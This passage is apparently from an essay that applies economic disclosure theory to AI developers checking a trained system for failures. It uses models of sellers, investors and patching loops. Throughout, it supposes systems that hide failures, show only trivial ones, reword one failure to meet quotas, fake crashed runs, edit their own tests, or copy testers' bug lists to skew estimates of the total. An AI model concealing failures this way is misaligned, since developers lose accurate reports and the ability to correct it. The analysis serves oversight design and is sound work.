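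A receiver who expects the sender to hold more items on average is not necessarily more skeptical. Suppose the receiver first thinks that the sender holds zero, one or two items with probabilities of 40, 20 and 40 percent, then revises these to 20, 40 and 40 percent. The expected number rises from 1 to 1.2. Yet a sender who shows one item may now do better, because the probability that a sender with at least one item also has a second has fallen from 2/3 to 1/2. For a developer, believing that a system has many failures to report is different from believing that it has more failures than it has reported.

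The theorem applies to the receiver's best equilibrium and can fail in others. Rappoport gives an example with three types worth 0, 10 and −5, in which each can mimic those before it. Suppose the last two are equally likely. In the receiver's best equilibrium, the type worth 0 separates from the other two, which pool at 2.5. In another equilibrium, all three show only the evidence that the first type has. The type worth 10 would like to distinguish itself, but the receiver assumes that anyone who shows more is the type worth −5. The shared estimate is then 2.5 times the combined probability of the last two types. Raising that probability from two-thirds to 0.8 means the receiver expects the sender to have more evidence, but his action rises from 1.67 to 2.

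Two arguments give reason to expect the equilibrium that is best for the receiver. Rappoport cites a proof that if the sender has a small chance of being honest and showing everything, the only equilibrium outcome is close to this one. The receiver would also get this outcome if he could commit to his responses in advance. Neither argument guarantees that a developer and a trained system would reach this outcome.

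The receiver is also less skeptical when he is more confident that the sender shows everything regardless of the consequences, so a strategic sender gets a higher action. By the same reasoning, a developer with good reason to trust its systems in general gives more credit to a system that is an exception and conceals evidence.

### Evidence that builds up or that the sender chooses to collect

Because senders prefer receivers who expect little evidence, they have a reason to keep expectations low before the main disclosure. Rappoport considers an entrepreneur who first tries to build a prototype and may later obtain performance results. If she shows the prototype early, the investor will expect performance results later and will be more suspicious if she shows none. The investor decides only at the end. Rappoport finds that the early conversation never benefits him, whatever his preferences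 and initial beliefs, if and only if the final evidence reveals the order in which the investigations took place. Performance results reveal this order when the test requires a prototype.

The patching loop raises the same concern. A system that reports a failure in one round shows that it can recognize failures of that kind, so silence in the next round looks worse. If early reports moved the developer's belief about p from 0.5 to 0.9 in the uniform model, the estimate after silence would drop from 0.414 to 0.240. A system that anticipated this drop would have a reason to appear unable to recognize failures from the start, unless its training rewarded each round separately.

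A sender may also decide what evidence to look for. In Shishkin's *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (2022), an entrepreneur designs a test of her project. The test produces evidence only with some fixed probability, called its reliability, and she can hide the evidence by claiming that the test produced none. The investor accepts the project if he expects it to be better than his alternative, whose value only he knows. When reliability is low, the entrepreneur chooses a pass/fail test. When it is high, the test also reveals the exact quality of middling projects but still groups the best ones together and, separately, the worst ones. She gains nothing from detail about bad projects because she would hide it anyway.

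Higher reliability raises the pass mark if the investor always sees which test the sender chose, and lowers it if he sees the test only when she discloses a result. In the second case, a more reliable test makes him more suspicious when he hears nothing, so failing does her more harm and she picks a test that is easier to pass. In a related model, *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) finds that a sender who can prove sufficiently good news reveals everything she has learned and influences the receiver only through what she chose not to learn.

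### Kinds of evidence the receiver has never thought of

A receiver who thinks there is even a small chance of hidden evidence will discount silence a little. In the uniform model with p = 0.01, the price after silence is 0.499 instead of 0.5. But he can't discount silence about something that has never occurred to him. Economists call this *unawareness*, meaning that the receiver lacks the concept and not just the information.

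Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, show how unawareness stops unraveling. Li and Schipper (2017), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, based an experiment on this argument. In the experiment, a good has low or high quality and may have a certain feature, which is useful in a high-quality good and harmful in a low-quality one. The seller earns $4 for each unit she sells. A buyer who has never thought of the feature values the good as if the feature were absent.

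| Good | Units a fully informed buyer wants | Units an unaware buyer wants if he learns only the quality |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality, with the feature | 1 | 2 |
| Low quality, without it | 2 | 2 |
| High quality, without it | 3 | 3 |
| High quality, with the feature | 4 | 3 |

If the buyer knows that the feature exists, the usual unraveling argument applies. A seller of a low-quality good without the feature would prove its absence, so a seller who proves only low quality must have a good with the feature, and the buyer takes one unit. If the buyer is unaware of the feature, its absence is already his default assumption. The seller of the first good in the table therefore says nothing about it, sells two units and earns $8 instead of $4, while the buyer's payoff falls from 14 to 8. The seller of a high-quality good with the feature mentions it, because this raises her sales from three units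 to four. With an unaware buyer, quality still unravels completely, but sellers disclose the feature only when it raises their sales.

The seller cannot protect herself with a vague statement. Even if she said only "it may or may not have the feature," the buyer would learn that there is something to ask about and would then assume the worst.

Ordinary equilibrium suits this situation poorly because it presumes that players know how others behave, and a player who discovers a new possibility during the game could not have learned beforehand how others would behave in light of it. Heifetz and colleagues instead eliminate strategies in rounds. In each round, a player keeps a strategy only if it is a best reply to some cautious belief, meaning one that gives positive probability to everything the other player might still do. When the players are fully aware, this procedure reproduces unraveling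 from the best quality down, because a vague message always risks a lower price. Caution does not help a buyer who is unaware of the feature, because he is cautious only about possibilities he can conceive of.

When someone raises a new possibility, the receiver can also ask why they mentioned it. In an example that Heifetz and colleagues adapt from Ozbay (2007), a decision maker knows of only one state of the world and plans to take the action that suits it. An informed announcer can mention a second state. If the first state were certain, both would be happy with the planned action, and the announcer would have no reason to speak. A decision maker who hears of the second state should therefore conclude that the first is not certain and switch to the action that suits the second.

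Experimental support for the theory is weak so far. In the 2017 design, pairs of participants played 15 rounds in which only quality varied. The feature appeared in the sixteenth round, and the experimenters told either both players or only the seller about it. In the preliminary results, unraveling was less common when buyers were unaware, but the difference was only marginally significant. In the 2025 version of *Disclosure under Unawareness*, Li and Schipper report results that match the prediction. However, these results arose because buyers were confused when sellers naively brought up the feature, rather than because, as in the theory, sellers with bad news kept quiet about it.

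A developer faces the analogous problem when a system might fail in a way the developer has never considered. A developer might check a coding system for wrong answers and security holes without anyone there having considered that the system might edit its own tests. If so, the system's silence about edited tests will not lower the developer's estimate of it. The developer cannot fix this by adjusting p, because it has no p for a possibility that nobody there has considered. But someone other than the system could raise the possibility without knowing whether this particular system edits its tests.

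Many developers suspect that they are missing something without knowing what, unlike the buyer in Heifetz and colleagues' model, and this difference could matter a good deal. In the model, the seller of a low-quality good without the feature has no reason to mention the feature, because the buyer already assumes the best. If the buyer paid a little less to allow for unknown problems, this seller would gain by naming the feature and proving that her good lacks it. The buyer would then know to be suspicious of sellers who did not offer the same proof. General suspicion could therefore restart unraveling, but only where a sender can prove that a problem is absent.

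## Theory: when the sender shows a few items from a large pool

A sender often has more evidence than the receiver can take in. A newspaper has room for only a few of the day's stories, and an applicant may send only two letters of recommendation. A sender who fills the space allowed leaves no suspicious gap, but she can still mislead by choosing which items to show.

Milgrom's 1981 paper includes a short model of this problem. A salesman holds N pieces of data about a product, and the buyer can absorb only K of them. Each item is an independent draw, and better products tend to produce better items. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that every hidden item is no better than the worst one shown. If the salesman shows fewer than K items, the buyer assumes the missing ones are as bad as possible. Replacing any shown item with a better one therefore raises the buyer's estimate, so the salesman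 shows the K most favorable items.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, call this equilibrium *maximally selective* and base a laboratory experiment on a version of the model. The receiver's skepticism still makes the sender fill all K slots, but it cannot make the sender reveal the other N − K items, because the sender can show only K.

In their version, the sender also knows the truth about the source of the items but can't prove it, because a bad source sometimes produces excellent items. This allows odd equilibria, such as one in which the sender never shows anything because the receiver would take any item, even the best, as a sign of a bad source. Farina and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the receiver to respond more favorably to better evidence. Every equilibrium that meets this requirement has the same outcome as the maximally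 selective one.

### One item from a pool of 1, 10 or 50

In the experiment, a source is good or bad with equal probability, and each item it produces has a grade from A to D. A good source yields an A 45 percent of the time, a B 25 percent, a C 20 percent and a D 10 percent. A bad source yields an A 10 percent of the time, a B 20 percent, a C 25 percent and a D 45 percent.

Suppose the sender can show one item and shows her best. If she holds ten items, she has at least one A with probability 1 − 0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.997 when the source is good and 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.651 when it is bad. A receiver who sees an A should therefore assign probability 0.997 / (0.997 + 0.651) ≈ 0.60 to the source being good. The table gives the same calculation for other pools. Its last column shows *informativeness*, which Farina and colleagues define as the correlation between the truth and the receiver's action.

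| Items held (N) | Chance that a bad source yields an A to show | Chance that the source is good, given an A | Chance that the source is good, given a B | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 82% | 56% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 34% | 73% | 17% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 65% | 60% | 0.8% | 0.45 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 50% | almost 0 | 0.05 |

As N grows, two effects change how much the receiver learns, in opposite directions. A sender with a bad source is more likely to have an A to show, so an A becomes weaker evidence of a good source. Farina and colleagues call this the *imitation effect*. A B becomes stronger evidence of a bad source, because a sender with a good source and ten items almost always has something better to show. They call this the *revelation effect*. In this example, the revelation effect is stronger up to about four items, and the receiver learns more from the best of four items than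 from a single random one. With 50 items, a B would still identify a bad source, but the receiver sees anything other than an A only about once in 400 cases.

Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, had already found that informativeness can rise and then fall as the pool grows when the sender shows one item with two possible values. Farina and colleagues extend this to any number of shown items, K, and any finite number of grades. They prove that for a fixed K, informativeness falls to zero as the pool size, N, grows, because nearly every sender can then fill her slots with top grades.

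For a fixed N, informativeness rises with K, because a receiver who sees the best three items learns everything he would have learned from the best one, and more. Three As make a good source 99 percent likely if the sender held only three items, 93 percent if she held ten and 53 percent if she held 50. The As are weaker evidence when a bad source could easily have produced enough of them to fill the slots. Out of 50 items, a bad source produces five As on average, so it can usually fill three slots but rarely ten. Showing ten As from a pool of 50 would therefore make a good source about 98 percent likely.

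### When the receiver does not know the size of the pool

A receiver who believes that N is 1 when it is really 10 will be far too confident. When he sees an A, he thinks there is an 18 percent chance that the source is bad, but the true figure is 40 percent. His mistake about a B is even larger. He takes it as mildly good news, with a 56 percent chance that the source is good, when it nearly proves that the source is bad.

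If he knows that he is unsure of N, he can allow for it. Suppose N is equally likely to be 1 or 10, whatever the quality of the source. Senders with ten items are much more likely to have an A, so seeing one is itself a reason to suspect a large pool. It raises the probability that N is 10 from 50 to 75 percent. His estimate should therefore be 66 percent, not the 71 percent he would get by averaging 82 and 60.

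Milgrom mentioned a random N that the buyer cannot verify as a promising way to model concealment but did not pursue it. Farina and colleagues show that their main results about N still hold when only the sender knows its value, in the case of two states, two grades and one slot.

Shin (2003), in *Disclosures and Asset Returns*, lets the sender show as many items as she likes but leaves the receiver unsure how many she has. Each item is a success or a failure, and she shows only the successes. This is the Dye model applied to each item separately. Suppose a company has ten projects, each equally likely to succeed or fail, and its manager has learned the outcome of each with probability one half. She reports four successes. For each of the other six projects, she either doesn't know the outcome or is hiding a failure, so the chance that it succeeded is 0.25 / (0.5 + 0.25), or one third. Investors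 should therefore expect six successes in total. If they treated the unreported projects as average, they would expect seven.

### When a larger pool helps the receiver

The loss of information in the table depends on the grades having a ceiling. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, study the case without a ceiling, where each item equals the true value plus random noise and the sender shows the highest items in her pool. If the receiver knows the size of the pool, he can correct for the upward bias. How much he learns then depends on whether the highest of many draws varies more or less than a single draw.

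Whether selection helps the receiver depends on the distribution of the noise. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten draws has a standard deviation of only 0.59, so the receiver learns more from a selected item than from a random one. As the pool grows without limit, the receiver approaches full information, though very slowly. With exponential noise, where extreme values are more common, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.24, so selection hurts the receiver. Di Tillio and colleagues give general conditions for each case.

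This suggests that a developer learns almost nothing from the best of 50 outputs if the test is pass or fail and even a poor system sometimes passes. If the test gives an open-ended score, the best of 50 could be more useful than one random output.

However, the receiver can correct for the size of the pool only if he knows it. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about the amount of selection tends to hurt him. The clearest case is noise with a Gumbel distribution, for which selection only shifts every result upward. Choosing the best of ten adds exactly the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. A receiver who knows the sender had ten draws subtracts 2.3 and loses nothing. If he does not know whether the sender had one draw or ten, he cannot distinguish a source with one draw from a source that is 2.3 points worse and had ten.

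A receiver who is unaware of selection is not always worse off. Suppose he must accept or reject a source, finds both options equally attractive beforehand, and the noise is symmetric. If he expects a random item but gets the better of two, he accepts more bad sources and rejects fewer good ones, and the two changes cancel exactly. Error rates of 20 percent each, for example, become 36 and 4 percent. The changes do not cancel for larger pools. With the best of ten, he would accept 89 percent of bad sources.

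### Evidence without an upper limit

In all of these examples, the pool has a maximum size. A sender known to hold at most ten items could remove all doubt by showing ten, if there were room. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* considers a sender who can never do this. In its example, a new hedge fund trades privately before it opens to investors, who do not know when the trading began. The manager can leave out the oldest weeks but cannot skip weeks in the middle. However long a record she shows, she may have left out earlier weeks with worse results, so investors always remain somewhat skeptical.

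Still, investors also learn from the length of the record they are shown. Suppose weekly returns are high or low, and the full record is high, low, high. The manager could show all three weeks or only the last one, and either way high weeks outnumber low ones by one. In equilibrium she shows all three. A manager with only one week of returns could not, so investors respond better to the longer record.

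Managers sometimes even show poor early weeks that they could have cut. If every manager with mostly low returns showed nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that a manager with only slightly more low weeks than high ones would do better by showing everything. So some of these managers show their poor records, up to the point where investors treat those records and an empty one alike. This result assumes that managers tell the whole truth when it doesn't hurt them and that investors take unexpected messages at face value.

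### Asking a system for a few outputs or a few failures

The model in these papers, which are not about AI systems, applies fairly directly to a developer who asks a system for three examples of its work. If the system can make 50 attempts and return the best three, all three can be genuine and the developer may still learn almost nothing. With the grades above, three As would raise the developer's estimate only from 50 to 53 percent. This can happen without any intention to mislead, since a program that generates many drafts and keeps the highest-scoring ones selects in the same way. The developer may also not know how many drafts there were.

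One natural remedy, a quota requiring the system to return exactly three examples, does little when N is large relative to K, as Farina and colleagues explain. A quota prevents the sender from leaving slots empty, but a sender with a large pool already wants to fill them, since even a bad source with ten items has at least three above the lowest grade 97 percent of the time. The examples are uninformative because of how the sender chooses them, which the quota does not affect.

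The same problem arises when the developer asks for failures, because the system can show its least serious ones. Suppose a safe system and a dangerous system each have 50 failures, and 45 percent of the safe system's are trivial, compared with 10 percent of the dangerous system's. If the developer asks for three and gets three trivial ones, the chance that the system is safe is again only 53 percent. Patching all three would leave every serious failure in place.

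The model fits this case less well because it assumes that the size of the pool is unrelated to quality. A system with 300 failures is presumably worse than one with three, but both can report three when asked. A developer who sets K at three therefore can't tell from the number of reports which kind of system it has.

Asking again after each patch can help because it works like a larger K. A dangerous system with five trivial failures would run out of them in the second round and have to report something serious or fall short of the quota. But this works only if the developer counts failure modes rather than failing inputs. Otherwise, the system could meet every quota by rewording one trivial failure.

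## Theory: a system that can prove its failures but not their absence

A system can prove that it fails by returning a failing input, but no input can prove that it never fails. When a developer asks for three failing inputs, a system with no failures has nothing to return. A system hiding hundreds of failures can also return nothing, so the developer cannot tell the two apart.

Unraveling cannot start when a system can prove its failures but not their absence. The economists cited here were not writing about AI systems, so the argument below applies their theory to AI and is not one of the theory's results.

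A developer can sometimes prove that a system has no failures by testing every possible input. This is feasible for a function that takes two whole numbers between 0 and 255, which has 65,536 possible inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of just ten fragments, so the developer has to sample. If 3,000 inputs drawn at random from ordinary use produce no failure, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, since a rate that high would have produced at least one failure 95 percent of the time. This is useful evidence that failures are rare, but it doesn't prove that there are none. It also comes from the developer's sampling rather than the system's disclosures, and it assumes that the system behaves the same way under test as in use.

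### Why the best system cannot go first

Unraveling begins with the best type. Grossman's seller with a full box prints "100 apples" on the label, which no seller with fewer apples can match. If sellers could instead prove that they had rotten apples but not that they had none, the seller with no rotten apples would have nothing to print. Every other seller could then leave the label blank too.

Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, uses the term *linear disclosure* for games in which the possible states are ordered and better states come with more messages. In his example, a person can prove that she has at least any amount up to her actual wealth, so nobody poorer can imitate the richest person. Failures are more like debts. A borrower can produce any of her loan agreements but cannot prove that there are no others, so everyone can imitate a person without debts.

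*Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) gives a condition that covers both cases. One type wants to *masquerade* as another if it would gain from being mistaken for it. A full-disclosure equilibrium requires an *evidence base*, which means that each type has its own message that no type wanting to masquerade as it can send. Someone with $50,000 can show a balance of $50,000, and the only other people who could show that balance are richer and don't want to be mistaken for someone with less. A system without failures can only stay silent, but every other system can also stay silent and would gain from being mistaken for one without failures. There is therefore no evidence base, and full disclosure cannot be an equilibrium.

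Escudé notes that several earlier papers found that unraveling breaks down when some types have no message that separates them from all the others. Failing inputs are distinctive because the type without such a message is the best one.

### Three systems

Suppose a system has 0, 1 or 2 failures, all equally likely, and its quality is 2 minus the number of failures. The developer's action is an estimate of the quality, and every system's payoff increases with that estimate. A system can show any number of failures up to the number it has. These types are *nested*, because a system with more failures can send every message that a system with fewer can.

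If all three systems stay silent, the estimate is 1. The system without failures is worth 2 but cannot prove it. The system with one failure could show it, but the developer would know only that there was at least one, so the estimate could not rise above 1. The system with two failures has no reason to show either. Silence from all three is therefore an equilibrium.

Extreme skepticism doesn't help. Suppose the developer assumes that a silent system has two failures and gives it an estimate of 0, but gives an estimate of 1 to a system that shows one failure. Both systems with failures will then show exactly one, and only the perfect system will stay silent and get an estimate of 0. Once the developer notices this and raises the estimate after silence, the other two go back to hiding their failures. Skepticism therefore does the most harm to the perfect system, whereas with the five sellers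 it hurt only those who had something better to show.

### A proof for any number of failures

The same conclusion holds in every equilibrium, for any number of possible failures and any prior probabilities. Let k be the number of failures a system has, v(k) its quality, which falls as k rises, and a(k) the estimate it receives in equilibrium.

A system with k + 1 failures can send any message that a system with k failures can send, so it can always get an estimate at least as high. Therefore, a(k) never falls as k rises.

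In equilibrium, the developer's estimate also has to be right on average. It matches the average quality of the systems that send each message. Among all the systems that receive an estimate of 1.4, for instance, the average quality is 1.4. This means that a can replace v inside the averages below:

Cov(a, v) = E[av] − E[a]E[v] = E[a²] − E[a]² = Var(a).

So the covariance of estimate and quality, which measures whether the two move together, equals the variance of the estimate. Quality falls with k and the estimate does not, so the covariance cannot be positive. Since a variance cannot be negative, both must be zero. Every system therefore receives the same estimate, which is the average the developer started with.

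For the three systems, the covariance is (a(0) − a(2))/3. It could be positive only if the system with no failures received a higher estimate than the system with two failures, which can always imitate the system with none.

The developer may still learn something even if the estimate doesn't change. A system with one failure neither gains nor loses by showing it, because its quality is 1 and the average quality of the other two systems is also 1. If senders tell the whole truth whenever they lose nothing by it, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* assumes, this system will show its failure. The developer cannot reward it for doing so, because if showing one failure raised the estimate above 1, the system with two failures would also show one of them.

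*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) points out that games in which senders can prove only part of what they know typically have many equilibria, which differ in how the receiver interprets messages that nobody sends. The nested game also has many equilibria, but the proof covers all of them, so the developer's estimate does not depend on which one occurs.

The result also depends little on the developer's payoff. Rappoport's framework leads to the same pooling for any receiver whose payoff is smooth and who has a single best action for every belief. A developer that only decides whether to ship does no better. If it shipped some systems and held back others, it would be shipping the ones with more failures, and unless it was indifferent, it would want to reverse the decision.

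### When the developer fixes what it sees

So far the developer only forms an estimate. Patching changes the game because it removes the failures a system shows. Suppose the developer fixes everything it is shown and then estimates the quality of what remains. If every system shows all its failures, every system ends up with none, and the developer can give the top estimate however many it saw. This is an equilibrium, since no system can improve on the top estimate. But it is fragile, because a system that showed nothing would also receive the top estimate, and even a slight advantage in keeping a failure would then make it hide that failure.

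Let the system gain B from deployment and lose c for each behavior the developer trains away. The table compares two developers. The first does not know how many failures there are and ships after fixing the ones it has seen, even if it has seen none. The second knows there are exactly three, perhaps because users have complained of three distinct problems that it cannot reproduce, and ships only after fixing all three.

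| Failures the system shows | Payoff if the total is unknown | Payoff if the developer knows there are three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 0 |
| 1 | B − c | −c |
| 2 | B − 2c | −2c |
| 3 | B − 3c | B − 3c |

The system does best by showing nothing when the developer does not know the total. If the developer does know it, the system shows all three behaviors when B is at least 3c (at exactly 3c it is indifferent) and none otherwise. It never shows only one or two, because it would lose those behaviors without gaining deployment. If B is 10 and c is 2, showing all three gives the system a payoff of 4. If c is 4 instead, the payoff would be −2, so the system shows none and the developer does not ship.

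The comparison of B with 3c resembles the condition Bertomeu and colleagues derived for costly disclosure, where a cost prevents full disclosure only if it outweighs the benefit. In the AI example, the benefit exists only because the developer knows the total number of failures. After seeing two, it knows that one is missing, so the system can no longer pass for one that has shown everything. The threshold rises with the number of failures, and a system known to have ten would need B to be at least 10c. Disclosure is therefore hardest to obtain from the systems with the most failures.

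The outcome depends heavily on whether the developer knows how many failures the system has. If the developer believes there are three when there are five, the system can show three, keep the two it would lose most by giving up, and be deployed with them. If there are only two, the system can never satisfy the developer and is blocked, even though it has fewer failures.

### Estimating the total from two lists

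A developer that cannot know the total might try to estimate it. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, for people who may be missing from official records. *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* explains that the method infers the number of unobserved people from the overlap between two lists, or preferably more.

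Suppose testers find 20 failures and the system, asked separately, reports 40. Eight are on both lists. The system has therefore reported 40 percent of the failures that the testers found. If it has also reported 40 percent of all failures, its 40 reports imply a total of 100:

20 × 40 / 8 = 100.

The two lists contain 52 different failures, so about 48 remain to be found. The estimate is rough, because with lists this short the overlap could easily have been 6 or 10, which would imply totals of 133 or 80. Even so, the developer could conclude from it that the search was far from complete.

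Now suppose the system can see the testers' list, for instance in a bug tracker. It reports all 20 of those failures and 20 others. The overlap is 20, so the estimated total is 20 × 40 / 20 = 40, which is the number of failures on the two lists together. The developer concludes that every failure has been found, but 60 remain. The system gave up very little by reporting the testers' 20 failures, because the developer was going to fix them anyway.

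Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, describe the same problem in public health. When one agency refers people to another, their names appear on both lists, but the second appearance is not evidence of how many people are on neither list. Jones and colleagues call the referred people "precaptured" and compare them to fish that someone sets aside from the first net and adds to the second catch.

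Jones and colleagues illustrate the problem with users of heroin and crack cocaine in England in 2009–2010. Three lists, covering drug treatment, probation and arrests for possession, contained 192,551 different people. The lists were not independent, because courts can put an arrested person on probation and criminal justice agencies send people to treatment. The researchers fitted 11 statistical models, each making different assumptions about how the lists were related. Four fitted the data perfectly, and these gave estimated totals of 288,000, 373,200, 404,000 and 927,000 users. The usual rules for choosing a model would have selected the one that gave 927,000, which was more than three times the published estimate and which experts considered infeasible. Since all four fitted equally well, only outside knowledge of how the lists came about could help in choosing between them.

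Jones and colleagues also simulated data with referrals and a true total of 200,000. A model that treated the lists as independent estimated 154,400 (95 percent confidence interval 153,700 to 155,100). A developer could likewise get a precise estimate that was badly wrong. With only two lists, it could not test for independence, because it would have three counts (failures on the first list only, on the second only, and on both) and would need all three to estimate the total and the share of failures each list captures.

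The estimate can be wrong even if neither list is copied from the other. Suppose that 50 of the 100 failures are easy to find and the other 50 never appear in either search. If the testers find 40 percent of the easy ones and the system independently reports 80 percent of them, the lists again have 20 and 40 entries, with an overlap of about 16. The estimated total is then 50, which is correct for the easy failures but leaves out all the others.

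For the same reason, two teams of human testers who never speak to each other may not produce independent lists of failures. If the system does not exhibit a certain failure under test, neither team will find it, and a large overlap between their lists will show only that both searched the same part of the problem well.

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which applied capture-recapture to French hospital and drug-safety records, lists further conditions. Both sources must define a case the same way, and the researchers must recognize when two records describe the same case. A developer therefore has to count failure modes here too. Treating rewordings of one failure as different failures would make the developer miss overlaps and overestimate the total.

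The population must also be closed, meaning nothing enters or leaves it between the two counts. Patching violates this condition because it removes some failures and may create others. A developer should compile both lists from the same version of the system before fixing anything.

### What an end to new failures means

In the patching loop, a falling count of new failures does not show that few failures remain. Suppose six rounds of testing reveal 30, 15, 8, 4, 2 and 1 new failures, and the seventh reveals none. The system described earlier, with 100 failure modes of which testing reveals 60, could produce exactly these counts while the other 40 stay undetected. Extrapolating the trend would not help, because the counts include only failures that the tests can reveal.

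After patching, a clean test result is weaker evidence that a system has few failures. The system now passes partly because the developer has removed the failures that those tests detect. A clean result from a different kind of test would therefore be more informative than another from the same kind.

In learning theory, a *mistake bound* is a guaranteed limit on how many mistakes a learner will make. Suppose that one of 1,024 candidate rules is correct, and that a learner answers each question by following the majority of the candidates it has not yet ruled out. Each time the majority is wrong, the correction lets the learner discard at least half of the remaining candidates. Ten halvings leave a single rule, so the learner needs at most ten corrections.

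However, the learner discards candidates only when someone shows it a mistake. If nobody shows it some kind of error, it can keep making that error indefinitely without using any of the ten corrections. After seven corrections and then a long period with none, the learner may have found the correct rule, or it may still be following a wrong one whose errors nobody has shown it. Developers of neural networks do not usually have even a limit on how many corrections the errors they find will require, because training on one failure does not rule out half of the alternatives and can introduce new failures.

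*Counterexample-guided synthesis* is a patching loop studied in computer science. One program proposes a solution, and another, the verifier, looks for an input on which the solution fails. The first program uses that input to revise its solution, and the process repeats. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) includes a version in which the verifier returns only counterexamples smaller than the largest example seen so far. If no such counterexample exists, the verifier returns nothing, even if there are larger ones.

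Suppose the correct program accepts only the numbers from 1 to 10, and the current proposal also accepts everything above 1,000. If the largest example so far is 50, this verifier finds nothing wrong. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) also describes verifiers with a fixed limit, such as those that search only for failures below a certain number of steps.

If a verifier reports no failures, an engineer who knows its limit can conclude that there are none below that limit. A developer that relies on a trained system to report failures does not know the corresponding limit, which may not depend on anything as simple as size. For example, the system might report wrong answers in arithmetic but never report edits to its own tests, so the developer could not infer from the absence of reports that no such edits occurred.

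### If the system is not a strategic player

One objection to this theory is that a trained system may report some failures and miss others without responding to the developer's beliefs.

The objection matters a great deal for the covariance result. The next table uses the same three equally likely systems as before and shows what a developer who knows how systems report should believe after silence.

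| How systems report their failures | Estimated quality after silence |
|---|---|
| They show every failure | 2 |
| They show each failure with probability one half, at random | 1.43 |
| Half show every failure and half choose strategically | 1.25 |
| They all choose strategically | 1 |

Silence from a haphazard reporter is good news, because a system with two failures would stay silent only a quarter of the time. In the third row, the systems that show every failure are what Rappoport calls honest types. A developer that wrongly assumed strategic behavior would ignore real information. The opposite mistake seems more dangerous, because a developer that assumed haphazard reporting when the systems were strategic would estimate the average quality of silent systems at 1.43 when it was only 1.

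Yet the proof does not require a system to deliberate. It uses two facts: systems with more failures receive estimates at least as high as systems with fewer, and the developer's estimates are right on average. Training could produce the first even if the system has no foresight. If developers repeatedly keep the version that receives the better estimate, they will tend to discard versions that display their failures. Whether training works this way is an empirical question, and this selection pressure could be too weak or inconsistent to have much effect.

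The example with B and c also requires that the system lose something when the developer trains a behavior away, and that its reports respond to the developer's rule for shipping. If the system's tendency to report is fixed, a developer that learns the total number of failures will know how many went unreported, but knowing this will not by itself produce more reports.

The remaining conclusions need only selective output, meaning that some failures are less likely to come to light than others. They hold whatever the cause, even if the system has no preference about what the developer finds. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted that red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, had missed various faults in general-purpose AI models. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) explains that failures which emerge only in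 rare or critical situations are particularly challenging because it is often unclear how to look for them. If both the testers and the system miss such failures, capture-recapture will underestimate the total number of failures, and if every round of testing misses them, patching will leave them in place.

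## Theory: what the developer can change by rewards, checks and commitments

So far, the developer has mostly interpreted what a system shows, but the developer also decides how to test the system, what to reward and how to respond to a report. Each decision changes what a sender gains by staying silent. As before, most of the applications to trained systems extend the theory. The worked figures for houses come from the uniform version of the Dye model, in which 90 percent of owners have a report.

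### Searching for hidden evidence

In that model, owners hide a report if it proves a value below 0.240, and 21.6 percent of all houses have a hidden report. Suppose an investigator searches for hidden reports before the sale, finds half of them and shows those to the buyer, but owners face no penalty. Owners respond by hiding more reports, and the cutoff rises to 0.299.

This happens because the search makes silence look better. When it finds nothing, the buyer thinks it more likely that the owner never had a report. The owners who remain silent after the search are the 10 percent without reports and half of those who are hiding one. The price they receive, x, therefore satisfies

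x = [0.1 × 0.5 + 0.45x × x/2] / [0.1 + 0.45x],

which gives 0.299. An owner whose report turns up gets the price she would have got by showing it, so trying to hide it costs her nothing.

The search still helps the buyer. The share of owners who try to hide a report rises to 26.9 percent, but half of them fail, so only 13.5 percent of houses end up with a hidden report. The buyer's average squared error falls from 0.019 to 0.016.

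*The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2020) proves a general version of this result for a company whose value an outside analyst may also discover. More analyst coverage makes managers disclose less if the analyst mostly finds what they already know, and more if the analyst mostly finds what they don't know. The market ends up better informed in both cases, because the analyst's findings correct the prices of good and bad companies alike, while only managers near the cutoff change their behavior, and the market prices their companies almost correctly anyway. The paper also cites studies of companies that lost analysts when brokerage firms merged or closed. These companies published more earnings forecasts, but this only partly reversed the fall in their shares' liquidity.

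A developer can use this distinction when it designs a check on the system that hides low test scores by claiming that the run crashed. If the developer searches for deleted logs, it can find only logs that exist, and the cutoff rises to 0.299, as it did for the houses. If it instead repeats half of the runs that supposedly crashed, it learns the score whether or not the claim was true. Repetition removes true and false claims at the same rate, so the remaining claims are as likely to be false as before and the cutoff stays at 0.240. Assuming that a repeated run gives the same score, hidden scores then make up 10.8 percent of runs, compared with 13.5 percent under the log search.

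### Penalties for hiding

Now suppose that an owner whose hidden report comes to light also pays a penalty c, and that the investigator finds hidden reports with probability q. If every owner with a report showed it, only owners without reports would be silent, and the price after silence would be 0.5. The owner of a worthless house has the most to gain from hiding. She gets 0 if she shows her report and an average of (1 − q) × 0.5 − qc if she hides it. Full disclosure therefore requires

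c ≥ (1 − q) / (2q).

The penalty must be at least the value of an average house (0.5) if the investigator finds half of the hidden reports, and at least nine times that value (4.5) if he finds a tenth.

If the penalty works, nobody incurs it. It can still deter people, because they can respond to a threat they have only heard about. Ordinary training adjusts a system in response to the rewards and penalties it actually receives, so a large penalty that the system almost never incurs may have little effect on its behavior. Improving detection seems more promising for a developer than increasing the penalty.

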